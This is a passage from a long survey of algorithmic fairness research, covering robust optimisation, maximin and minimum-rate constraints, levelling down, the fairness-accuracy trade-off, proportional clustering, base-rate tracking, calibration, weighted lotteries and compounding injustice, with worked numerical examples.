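minimise over θ: max E_G[loss(θ)], over all G with D(G, F) ≤ *r*.

Here θ is the model, F is the original distribution of the data, G is a reweighted version and D is the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far G is from F. If every group makes up at least a share α of the users, setting *r* = (1/α − 1)² ensures that no group's loss exceeds this maximum. For a smallest group of 20%, *r* is 16. Training takes three steps:

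1. Choose a loss level η.
2. Train the model to minimise the average of (loss − η)², counting any loss below η as zero.
3. Try other values of η and keep the one that gives the lowest bound on the worst-case loss.

When η is 0.5, a loss of 0.4 counts for 0, a loss of 0.7 counts for 0.04, and a loss of 0.9 counts for 0.16. The model therefore improves most for the people whose predictions have the highest losses, regardless of who they are.

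Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on the autocomplete system that Lundgard later criticised. They asked 1,000 online workers to use the system to retype tweets, some in African-American English and some in standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for standard American English. They simulated the long-run effects from the workers' answers rather than observing whether people left a real service.

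The lack of labels also limits the method's guarantees. The people with the highest losses may be unusual members of a well-served group, or false entries that somebody planted in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered historical disadvantage.

### Training with group labels

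Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use group labels during training, though the finished model does not need them. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest average loss of any group:

minimise over θ: max over groups *g* of E[loss(θ) | *g*].

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

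1. Draw a training example from one of the groups.
2. Increase that group's weight, by more if the loss on the example is high.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, taking a larger step if the group's weight is high.

With standard settings, the new method made no difference on the task of telling blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. The groups were combinations of hair colour and gender, and the smallest, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, so every group's training loss was already near zero and there was nothing for the weights to correct. On new photographs, average accuracy was about 95%, but accuracy for the worst-off group was 41%, with or without the new method.

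The method worked once Sagawa and colleagues kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping training early or adding a strong penalty on large parameters. In their main comparison, it raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. A simpler remedy, sampling every group equally often, reached 83.3% for the worst-off group. In a language task, the worst-off group's accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal sampling and 77.7% with the new method.

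Because these groups combine gender with actual hair colour, accuracy for blond men is the true positive rate for men. Maximin can therefore be applied to the same error rates that equalized odds compares, to improve the worst one instead of making them equal.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, set up maximin training as a game between two algorithms, a learner and a regulator:

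1. The regulator gives each group a weight, starting with its share of the population.
2. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × error), where η sets the speed of adjustment, so badly served groups gain weight.
4. After many rounds, the finished system makes each prediction with one of the learner's models, picked at random.

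If the learner could choose only between P, Q and R, it would start with P, which has an error of 12% at equal weights, compared with 12.5% for Q. With η set to 1, B's weight rises to 54% after one round and 58% after two, so the learner switches to Q in the third. B still has the higher error under Q, so its weight keeps rising and the learner stays with Q. The learner would not choose R at any set of weights, because Q makes fewer errors for both groups.

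After ln *K* / (2ε²) rounds, where *K* is the number of groups, the worst-off group's error is within ε of the best possible value. For two groups and an ε of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds. The proof assumes that the learner always finds the best model for the current weights, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most classification tasks.

Diana and colleagues compared their maximin method with one that equalises error rates, using the COMPAS data and groups defined by race and by sex. The highest error rate of any group was about 32.5% under their method, while the equalising method gave every group an error rate of 38% or 39%. As with R and Q, equality left every group worse off. These error rates are for the training data, so they show how well each method met its aim but not how it would perform on new defendants.

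A second version of the algorithm avoids maximin's more extreme sacrifices by letting the developer cap every group's error and then minimising the overall error. The cap can also apply to false positive rates. In the COMPAS data, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% for its worst-off group. Capping this rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%. A cap of zero gave an overall error of 44%, and a model can meet that cap by rating nobody as high risk.

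### Fairness methods that make everyone worse off

In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested a range of existing fairness methods on the celebrity photographs and found the same pattern as in the COMPAS comparison. Averaged over 13 attributes, such as whether a person wore glasses, every method reduced accuracy for both men and women. The gap narrowed because the better-served group lost more. This goes further than ordinary levelling down, which harms only the better-off group.

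Their explanation starts from the perfect fit to the training data that Sagawa and colleagues had observed. Prediction error has three sources: noise in the labels, the model's inability to fit the data, and variance, the extra error that appears on new cases. In a large image classifier the first two are close to zero, so the gap between groups is approximately the difference in variance. A fairness constraint on the training data cannot reduce that difference, because the model makes almost no errors there. It can still narrow the gap by making the model less accurate. A classifier that answers at random, or always gives the same answer, satisfies equalized odds perfectly. Published tests of fairness methods mostly reported average accuracy and the size of the gap, and readers cannot tell from these two figures whether the worse-off group has gained.

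Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its error on the worst-off group and collecting more data about that group. Since their set of photographs was fixed, they used an image generator to blend similar faces into new ones. With 10,000 training photographs, the new images raised average accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6% and accuracy for the worse-off gender from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 24.7 points, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model. The auditor would have had some reason for concern, because in the test on 13 attributes the new images improved accuracy but reduced true positive rates.

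### Strict egalitarianism by default

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted an extreme form of egalitarianism, usually without meaning to. Most fairness measures record only the difference between groups, so a method can score well by reducing that difference in any way. Demographic parity, for example, does not specify how many people a model should accept. Developers generally choose the most accurate model that satisfies parity, which usually lowers the better-off group's acceptance rate.

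Suppose a model accepts applicants whose chance of success is above 50%, which admits 40 of 100 from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. In each group, the ten people just above the cutoff have a 55% chance and the next ten up have a 70% chance. The ten just below it have a 45% chance and the next ten down have a 30% chance. Rejecting someone with a 55% chance, or accepting someone with a 45% chance, lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.1. Rejecting someone with a 70% chance, or accepting someone with a 30% chance, lowers it by 0.4.

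| Route to parity | Accepted (A, B) | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Meet in the middle | 30, 30 | 2 |
| Raise B to A's level | 40, 40 | 5 |
| Lower A to B's level | 20, 20 | 5 |

The most accurate route rejects ten members of A whom the model would otherwise have accepted. Whether this is levelling down depends on what the model distributes. If there are only 60 places, B cannot get ten more unless A gives up ten. If the supply is not limited, as with warnings about a health risk, the ten rejections in A help nobody, because B could have had its ten extra acceptances without them.

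Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two fairness toolkits to see whether common software behaves this way. They used Microsoft's Fairlearn to train decision trees on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, and made the trees deeper than in the sample so that the models could treat men and women differently. They imposed equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off group. Men were better off on the first two measures and women on the third. A reweighting method from IBM's AI Fairness 360, which the paper's text says was run on the German Credit data, gave the same result. Some of that toolkit's other samples did not improve fairness on their own training data.

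These runs confirm that the better-off group loses, but they don't show that its loss was avoidable. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and blame the standard practice of reporting a single gap between groups instead of a figure for each group.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system flags 90 of the white patients and 70 of the black patients. The hospital first lowers the cutoff for black patients until the system flags 80 of the 100. This causes more false alarms, but an unnecessary scan does much less harm than a missed cancer. If the hospital then decides it cannot accept more false alarms, it can still equalise the true positive rates, and so satisfy equal opportunity, by raising the cutoff for white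 patients. The system then misses ten more cancers in white patients without finding any more in black patients.

### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group to have at least a given selection rate, true positive rate or other measure of performance. Lowering a better-off group no longer counts as progress. In the example with 40 and 20 acceptances, a minimum selection rate of 30% raises B to 30 and leaves A at 40. B gains as much as it does when both groups move to 30, and one correct decision is lost instead of two. A minimum of 40% makes the selection rates equal without rejecting any more people from A, but five correct decisions are lost.

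Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this on the Adult data by adjusting each group's cutoff. As they raised the minimum selection rate, women's rate climbed until it reached men's, and then both rose together. When they raised women's rate only to its level under ordinary demographic parity, men's rate and accuracy did not fall, and overall accuracy was higher than under parity. Raising women's rate until it equalled men's reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. These results are again from the training data, which they used because the test data were noisier, so the minimum might not hold for new people.

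The constraint has the same mathematical form as the cap that Diana and colleagues had proposed, since a true positive rate of at least 80% is a false negative rate of at most 20%. As a theory of justice, it is a sufficiency rule, and the choice of model depends on where the minimum is set. A minimum accuracy of 80% permits P, the most accurate of the three models on average. A minimum of 82% rules out P and leaves Q as the best choice, and a minimum of 86% rules out all three.

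Minimum rates also require resources, since a hospital that flags more patients needs more scanners and staff. Mittelstadt and colleagues want institutions to provide these resources, but an institution that cannot do so must still divide a fixed number of places. A minimum selection rate can also hurt people who are likely to fail, as parity can.

### In defence of equality

Larry Temkin and some other philosophers hold that inequality is bad in itself. They reject the assumption behind the levelling-down objection, that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. Most of them also care about welfare, so they can say that R is better than Q in one respect, because it is equal, but worse overall. This position is consistent, but it does not give a developer a reason to use R. Kuppler and colleagues come closer to giving one when they say that nobody deserves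 more prediction errors than anyone else. But R makes more errors about members of B than Q does, so the people this principle should protect would have good reason to object to R.

Other defences appeal to the effects of equality. Large inequalities can encourage envy and a lack of self-respect among the worse off, and arrogance among the better off, which makes it harder for people to live together as equal citizens. Levelling down can reduce such inequalities, but it can also express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all to Black and white residents alike, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. The legal scholar Deborah Brake argues that such a response shows that the advantaged group would rather lose a benefit than share it.

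Brake contrasts this with Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's marriage law was in dispute. Officials meant this as a temporary step towards letting same-sex couples marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. A developer could similarly withhold an accurate model from group A until it also worked for group B. If A included most of the customers, the company would have a strong commercial reason to improve the model for B. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this could justify levelling down, but they point out that most levelling down in machine learning is accidental and invisible, so it puts no pressure on anyone.

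The best case for levelling down concerns competitive goods, whose value to one person depends on how much others have. Suppose applicants dictate their answers in a timed job test, and the speech recognition is 90% accurate for group A and 85% accurate for group B. Members of A spend less time on corrections and win more of the jobs. Lowering A's accuracy to 85% would not make the software any better for B, but it would improve B's chances of being hired, so it would redistribute jobs rather than level down. Brake makes a similar argument about college sport, where men's teams have long had more money than women's. Few colleges could afford to raise every team to the level of the best-funded men's teams, so she thinks the law should allow some cuts.

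This argument does not apply to cancer screening, because a missed cancer in one patient gives no advantage to another. Even in the job test, switching from Q to R would be harder to defend than lowering A's accuracy alone, since R also adds new errors for B.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Companies and researchers often state as a general fact that fairness reduces accuracy. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025), a draft by a law professor at Oxford, denies that a general trade-off exists. One of its arguments is that several definitions of fairness, including equalized odds and equal predictive value, are themselves about accuracy, so fairness under these definitions cannot conflict with accuracy. This does not follow, because the definitions require equal rates but not high ones. R has exactly equal accuracy and is the least accurate of the three models.

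Cofone's other main argument is stronger. Accuracy measures agreement with a recorded target, which is often a poor substitute for what the institution cares about. An employer may want good employees but train its model to find people who resemble its current staff. In the training programme from earlier, the record might show 30 qualified members of B when there are 40. A model that matches the record exactly is then wrong about ten of the 200 applicants, so its true accuracy is 95%. If the programme also accepts the ten whom the record missed, its measured accuracy falls to 95% and its true accuracy rises to 100%. But the correction has to find the right people, because accepting ten unqualified members of B instead would give the same measured accuracy and reduce true accuracy to 90%. Maximin methods also depend on the record, and Martinez and colleagues limit theirs to cases where the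 labels are trustworthy.

If the target and the set of available models are fixed, a fairness constraint cannot raise the highest accuracy achievable, because it only removes models from that set. But developers do not always have the best possible model. Zietlow and colleagues improved accuracy for both men and women by generating more varied images. But they found a trade-off when they divided the photographs into four groups, by gender and by the attribute the model had to recognise. With 160,000 photographs, concentrating new images on the worst-off group raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and lowered average accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%.

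In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) work out where the trade-off between fairness and the decision-maker's benefit becomes unavoidable. They consider every possible rule for making a yes-or-no decision from a given set of information, and identify the rules that give the decision-maker the most benefit at each level of fairness. Whether fairness is defined by equality, maximin, priority or sufficiency, the best rules always apply a cutoff to each person's chance of success, and the cutoff can differ between groups. The possible combinations of benefit and fairness depend on the population, the value of each outcome and the fairness measure, but not on how developers train the model.

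Some of these optimal rules are hard to defend because they select people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher one. This happens under certain fairness measures, where the best rule for a group has an upper cutoff. Dwork and colleagues had warned that a hostile employer could satisfy parity this way, but under these measures a well-meaning employer might also do it to get the best result. Separate cutoffs can also be illegal if they require the decision-maker to use race or sex. Wilms and Heitz give an example of a model that learned to apply different cutoffs to different groups without access to group membership.

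Their analysis is useful in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether a company could have met its goals with less inequality. If a lender's model falls short of the best possible combinations, the lender could have treated borrowers more fairly while meeting its own goals just as well. A model that already achieves one of those combinations can be made fairer only by setting back the lender's goals, and the court would have to decide whether the lender should accept that loss.

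## Proportionality to numbers, merit and claims, 2019 to 2026

Maximin rules and minimum rates protect a badly served group whatever its size. Proportional rules tie each group's share to some quantity. Those proposed since 2019 use numbers of people, base rates, the strength of people's claims and the burdens they bear.

### A centre for every n/k people

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen, Fain and colleagues, 2019) applies proportionality to clustering, in which an algorithm sorts people into clusters and picks a centre to represent each cluster. A centre might be a typical patient in a medical study or a park that serves nearby homes. People want a centre close to them, because a distant one represents them badly or takes too long to reach.

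With *n* people and *k* centres, any *n*/*k* people have a right to a centre of their own. If there are 100 people and 5 centres, any 20 people have this right. They have a justified complaint if they would all be closer to some other site *y* than to the centres the algorithm chose:

d(i, y) < D(i) for every person i among the 20,

where d(i, y) is the distance from person i to site y, and D(i) is the distance to the nearest chosen centre. A clustering is proportional if no group of 20 has such a complaint.

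Standard methods can fail this test because they minimise total distance. Chen and colleagues imagine a city that builds three parks for a suburb and two dense neighbourhoods, each with a third of the population. Minimising total distance puts two parks in the suburb, where people live far apart, and makes the two neighbourhoods share the third. Proportionality puts one park in each area. If one of the neighbourhoods is home to a racial minority, it gets its own park even when the planners have no data on race.

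Sometimes no proportional clustering exists. Suppose two distant towns have three residents each, and there are three parks, so any two residents have a right to one. One of the towns gets at most one park. The distances from its residents to the possible sites are:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Resident 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Resident 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Wherever the park is built, two of the three residents could halve their distance to it by moving it to another site. If it is at site 1, for example, residents 1 and 2 would both prefer site 3.

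Chen and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation, which their *Greedy Capture* method finds in four steps:

1. Draw a circle around every possible site and let all the circles grow at the same speed.
2. When a circle contains *n*/*k* people who do not yet have a centre, open a centre there and assign them to it.
3. Let the circles around open centres keep growing, and assign to them anyone else they reach.
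4. Stop when everyone has a centre.

The method guarantees that no group of *n*/*k* people could all cut their distance by a factor of more than 1 + √2, or about 2.4. Suppose 20 people want site *y*, and the farthest of them lives at distance *r* from it. The method would have opened *y* unless one of the 20 had already been captured by another centre within *r* of them. If that person lives at distance *s* from *y*, switching to *y* would cut their distance by a factor of at most *r*/*s*. The farthest person is at most 2*r* + *s* from the open centre, so their factor is at most 2 + *s*/*r*. The smaller of these two limits is never more than 1 + √2.

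No method can do much better in general. Chen and colleagues showed that a guarantee below 2 is impossible, and *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2026) raised this limit to 2.1508. *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (2026) cites Micha and Shah's finding that Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2 for straight-line distances, which would cover most maps.

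The rule guarantees nothing to groups smaller than *n*/*k*. With 100 people and 5 centres, that threshold is 20, so a village of 15 has no right to a centre, however far it is from everyone else. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage because a few outliers cannot distort the result. But those outliers may be a small minority, which maximin would put first.

*Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) points out that the rule can also underrepresent large groups. Suppose 80 of the 100 people live in one compact town and the rest live in four hamlets of five. One centre in the town and one in each hamlet would satisfy everybody's right to a nearby centre. This is an excellent result if the centres are parks, unless the town's park gets crowded. But if the centres are members of a citizens' panel, the town gets only one of the five seats for 80% of the population. A stronger rule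 that counts every 20 people towards another centre would give the town four. Which rule is better depends on whether people benefit from a second centre nearby.

### Matching the gap in base rates

Counting people ignores any difference in merit or risk. In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed *base-rate tracking*, under which groups' average scores may differ only as much as their base rates do. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, write the condition as

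E(A) − μ(A) = E(B) − μ(B),

where E is a group's average score and μ is its base rate. The idea is that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a matching difference between the groups to justify it. Eva also considered a version with ratios, E(A)/μ(A) = E(B)/μ(B).

If the base rates are 60% and 30%, the average scores must be 30 percentage points apart. In each row of this table, everyone in a group gets the same score.

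| Scores (A, B) | Base-rate tracking | Ratio version | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 70%, 40% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 70%, 35% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 0%, 0% | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Scores of 70% and 40% satisfy base-rate tracking although both are 10 points too high. The first row shows a more serious problem, because giving everyone their group's average satisfies all three conditions even though the best applicant in B gets a lower score than the worst applicant in A. If the training programme filled its 60 places with the highest scorers, it would take 60 random members of A, of whom only about 36 would be qualified. Base-rate tracking is therefore a poor measure of how well a model works for anyone, and calibration does not rule out this kind of stereotyping either.

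The ratio version is closer to Aristotle's formula. When the scores are simply decisions, it becomes Thorndike's rule, which gives 40 places to A and 20 to B. The difference version gives 45 places to A and 15 to B, so the programme turns away 15 qualified people from each group. A qualified member of A then has a 75% chance of a place, compared with 50% for a qualified member of B.

Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, compares the difference and ratio versions by supposing that each must hold for every possible division of the population into groups. Only a perfect predictor could then satisfy the difference version, whereas an algorithm that gave everyone a score of zero would still satisfy the ratio version. This is a reason to prefer the difference version for scores, but a weaker one for scarce places, which staff must divide even when they can predict perfectly.

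### Is calibration the only requirement?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that none of the standard statistical measures is a requirement of fairness, except perhaps calibration. He considers an algorithm whose scores match people's objective chances. Suppose everyone in one room has a 60% chance of having some trait, everyone in another has a 30% chance, and the algorithm gives them exactly those scores. Among people who turn out not to have the trait, the average score is 60% in the first room and 30% in the second. The scores are accurate and calibrated, but they violate the form of equalized odds that compares average scores.

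Stewart notes that base-rate tracking also survives this argument, because calibrated scores average to each group's base rate, which makes both sides of Eva's equation zero. Stewart reports a reply by Di Bello and Gong, who argue that unequal error rates may be harmless when scores match the true risks but unfair when they do not. Hedden's case shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair, but because real scores rarely match true risks, it does not show that any particular algorithm's unequal error rates are fair.

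Base-rate tracking, like calibration, conflicts with equalized odds. Stewart and colleagues prove that the two can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Suppose that in both groups people with the trait have an average score of 80% and people without it have an average of 20%. With base rates of 60% and 30%, the groups' average scores are 56% and 38%, a gap of 18 points instead of the 30 that base-rate tracking requires. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose another weaker form of calibration, which can hold alongside equalized odds in realistic cases.

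Eva denies that even calibration is necessary. In his example, an insurer scores drivers by their credit record alone, and the four groups are the same size:

| Drivers | Risk score | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

A score of 5% corresponds to a higher actual risk for young drivers than for old ones, so the scores are not calibrated by age. But young and old drivers have the same average score, 7.5%, and the same base rate, 3.75%. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both because the errors cancel out.

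In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) doubts that calibration would comfort an old driver with good credit who gets the same score as a riskier young driver. The algorithm also seems unfair to young drivers, since credit records predict nothing about them. These complaints are convincing because an insurer charges drivers individually, and an undercharged driver does not pay back an overcharged one.

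### Which group does a score refer to?

Hu raises a deeper objection to both conditions. Defenders of calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing for members of different groups. But everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can have a different meaning in each. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In Hu's example, Emily is a white woman of 20 with a risk score of 8. The share of people with that score who have the predicted outcome depends on the group:

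| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women of 20 | 70% |

The algorithm is calibrated by race and age, because the shares for black people and 35-year-olds are also 80%, but not by sex, because the share for men is 92.5%. Calibration by race therefore does not establish that Emily's own risk is 80%. Developers cannot solve the problem by calibrating for every group either, because for any imperfect algorithm one can define a group that contains only the people it gets wrong. Hu adds that anyone who could identify the right group for each person could read the correct probability directly from that group, and would not need calibration as a safeguard.

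The objection also applies to base-rate tracking. Eva argues that it is unfair to treat white loan applicants as much safer than black ones if the groups' default rates are similar. Hu replies that we can infer from this how to treat a particular applicant only if race is the right reference class for that applicant.

Calibration still has a use in audits. Hu accepts that people might defend it in other ways, for example as a tool for finding other kinds of unfairness. Given the gap between 67.5% and 92.5%, the algorithm's developer has good reason to look for information that better predicts women's outcomes. But Emily gets no comparable assurance from the algorithm passing the test by race.

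### Claims and weighted lotteries

In the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, an individual has a *claim* to a good if others owe it to her as a matter of fairness, because of her need, merit or desert. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, which is impossible when the good is indivisible, like a kidney. For these cases, Broome proposes a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better chances. A chance partly substitutes for the good itself, whereas giving the kidney outright to the patient with a marginally stronger claim would treat the other patient's claim as if it did not exist.

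Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this theory to algorithms. In their basic lottery, the chance that person i wins the next place is

c(i) / (sum of the claims of everyone still waiting),

where c(i) is the strength of i's claim. If all 90 qualified applicants to the training programme have equal claims, each has a two-thirds chance of one of the 60 places. On average 40 places go to A and 20 to B, so the lottery reproduces the proportional division without recording anyone's group.

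The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce a very unfair result, such as giving a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of surviving with it instead of one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among people near the cutoff. With 100 people and 20 places, the top 10 might get places outright, while the next 20 enter a weighted lottery for the other 10. This avoids the worst results but gives up part of Broome's principle, because the 70 people with the weakest claims get no chance.

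Their other argument for lotteries is that algorithms often misjudge claims. They tested this on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance, basing each person's claim to help on their risk of being out of work for at least a year. Of the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, only 63.3% had stayed unemployed that long. Allocating half of the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered this figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

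A second kind of lottery focused on people whose rankings were uncertain. Jain and colleagues retrained each model 11 times on random halves of the training data. Anyone ranked in the top quarter by all 11 versions got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had ranked them there. For one type of model, this assigned 32% of the places by lot and lowered performance by 0.2 percentage points. The losses are small because the ranking was already unreliable near the cutoff.

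Lotteries matter more when many institutions rank people in the same way. If four employers each interview the top quarter of the same ranking, three quarters of applicants get no interview. If each employer drew lots among equally qualified applicants, only 32% would get no interview (0.75⁴). In simulations with partial lotteries, Jain and colleagues found that giving up 2% of expected benefit could reduce the share of people whom every institution rejects by more than 20%. They exclude criminal justice from their proposal because a defendant's right to a correct verdict does not depend on how strong other defendants' cases are.

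### Costs borne

Proportionality can also apply to what people give up. The psychologist J. Stacy Adams argued in 1963 that people judge fairness by comparing their own ratio of outcomes to inputs, such as effort, with somebody else's. The criterion in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* has the same form, with the privacy risk from memorised data in place of effort:

R(A) / δ(A) = R(B) / δ(B),

where R is a group's rate of positive predictions and δ is the model's accuracy on the group's training data minus its accuracy on new data. This conflicts with demographic parity unless the model memorises both groups equally.

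One of the paper's models predicts from online biographies whether someone is a professor or a nurse. It predicted "professor" for about 86% of men and 33% of women, with memorisation gaps of 2.9 and 4.5 percentage points respectively. Divided by the gap, which measures risk, the rate of professor predictions was therefore about four times as high for men as for women. To equalise these ratios, however, the model would have to predict "professor" about 1.5 times as often for women as for men, whatever their actual jobs.

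The criterion works even less well when a positive prediction is harmful. In COMPAS, equal ratios would mean labelling more people as likely reoffenders in the group whose privacy was at greater risk. The paper reports that black defendants had more exposure and worse predictions. Yet at the privacy setting where the paper reports the most robust result, average memorisation was 0.65 points for both groups, so the difference between the groups came mainly from how often the model flagged them. In a larger income dataset, the paper found no reliable difference by race or sex. A direct attack on the models also did barely better than guessing, which suggests that any compensation for this risk should be small.

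### Fair procedures and just results

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, applies equality and proportionality to different questions. Hinsch considers a procedure fair if it has equal predictive value for every demographic group. A bank does not know who will default, so it can judge an applicant only by how reliable her score is. If bad ratings are wrong more often for women than for men, women who get them face a greater risk of an undeserved refusal. Given the conflict Chouldechova proved, Hinsch thinks unequal error rates alone do not make a procedure unfair.

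A possible objection is that people often know more about themselves than the institution does. Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he has no bomb, so the relevant risk for him is the false positive rate. But airport staff cannot share his certainty, and Hinsch denies that they must always act on what passengers know about themselves. Hu's argument is harder to answer because no imperfect model can have equal predictive value in every group, so Hinsch still needs a way to choose the groups in which it should be equal.

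Justice has two further requirements. The first is that the burdens on individuals must be proportionate to the institution's gains. A low credit rating may be a nuisance to a well-paid professional but a disaster for a poor person, even if the score is equally reliable for both. Hinsch thinks philosophy cannot determine how much burden is too much, and leaves that to a fair political process.

The second demand is proportional representation in positions of power, such as senior management and political leadership. People in these positions make decisions that affect everyone, and their judgment reflects interests that often differ between groups. Everyone therefore has a claim to a fair opportunity for their own groups to advance their members' interests.

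In the training programme with a perfect predictor, every division of places that admits only qualified people passes Hinsch's procedural test. If the programme trained senior officials and the two groups were equally large in the population, the argument from representation would support giving each group 30 places. That argument would not apply to a programme for electricians, so proportionality to population can support equal outcomes only for a limited set of positions.

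### When injustice has shaped the base rate

The main objection to proportionality is that it repeats past injustice whenever injustice has shaped the quantity that determines each group's share. Suppose that for every ten people the programme trains, one more member of their group qualifies the following year, perhaps because graduates advise younger relatives. Dividing the places 40 and 20 then raises the number qualified from 60 and 30 to 64 and 32. The next division is again 40 and 20, so the ratio never changes, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 people to 32. If past exclusion caused the original difference, the programme passes it on to every later class even though all its predictions are accurate. Jain and colleagues describe a similar pattern in medicine, where predictions of life expectancy partly reflect earlier access to treatment.

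One reply is that the damage depends on which quantity the shares are proportional to. Shares proportional to need favour the group that injustice has hurt, as with the women at Kuppler and colleagues' employment agency. Broome's theory allows for this because claims can rest on need as well as merit. The reply works for medical care and unemployment assistance, but less well for jobs that require a skill. An applicant whom injustice kept from learning the skill may have a strong claim to training but still be unable to do the job.

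Lotteries offer a partial remedy. If one applicant has a claim of 0.6 and another 0.3, a ranking always selects the first, while a weighted lottery gives the second a one-in-three chance. When winning strengthens a person's later claims, a lottery can stop an early advantage from deciding all later outcomes. But the odds still reflect the old inequality, because the person held back by injustice has the smaller chance.

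Hinsch replies that fair procedures are not enough for justice. Markets can produce unjust inequalities of income even when nobody discriminates, so a society needs redistribution as well as accurate and equal treatment. This is a good reason not to blame a lender's model for every inequality in its results, and leaving redistribution to other institutions avoids giving people loans they are unlikely to repay. The argument is less convincing as a defence of the training programme, because its places are themselves a means of redistribution. If correcting the inequality is left to other institutions and they do nothing, B will still get 20 places a year.

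## Past injustice as a reason to change predictions, 2019 to 2025

The predictions that give B only 20 places a year are accurate, so any objection to them must rest on something other than error. Since 2019, several legal scholars and philosophers have argued that the history behind a fact can be a reason not to hold it against people, even when the fact predicts well.

### Distorted data and real differences

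Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, gives two possible reasons why a crime prediction tool rates one racial group as riskier than another. One is distortion, most often because the tool predicts arrests and police are more likely to arrest offenders from one group. The other is a real difference in how often the groups commit the crime in question. Both can leave the same record. Suppose each group has 1,000 people:

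| | Offenders (A, B) | Share of offenders arrested (A, B) | Arrests (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | 200, 200 | 30%, 60% | 60, 120 |
| Real difference | 200, 400 | 30%, 30% | 60, 120 |

A tool trained on the arrests will rate B as twice as risky in either case. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can detect this kind of bias in the observed data without knowing how it arose.

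The right response depends on which explanation is true. Halving B's scores would correct the distortion in the first row. In the second row, it would make the tool miss many crimes by members of B, and because most crime occurs within racial groups, most of the victims would also be from B. Mayson therefore thinks officials should deal with distortion by predicting something that police practice does not skew, or abandon the tool if they cannot find such a target. When the difference is real, any change to the tool that removes it would hide a fact.

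Mayson stresses that a real difference is not evidence of anyone's innate tendencies. Where crimes of poverty vary by race, she blames segregation and a lack of resources and opportunity. Other differences run the opposite way. White men, for example, commit a disproportionate share of major financial crime because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance.

She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. Going back to judges' intuitions would replace a precise mirror with a cloudy one, since judges also learn from an unequal past. She proposes measuring risk honestly and responding to it with support instead of restraint wherever possible. On this view, injustice is a reason to change the decision but not an accurate prediction.

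### Compounding injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, as when sexist managers underrate women, from injustice that produces the traits the data accurately record, as when underfunded schools leave people without skills. More accurate data can help with the first problem but not the second, which Hellman therefore considers especially important.

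Her principle is that anyone deciding how to act has a reason not to compound an earlier injustice. An action compounds an injustice if it meets two conditions:

1. The person or institution acts on the basis of the injustice or its immediate effects.
2. The action worsens or entrenches the harm that the injustice caused.

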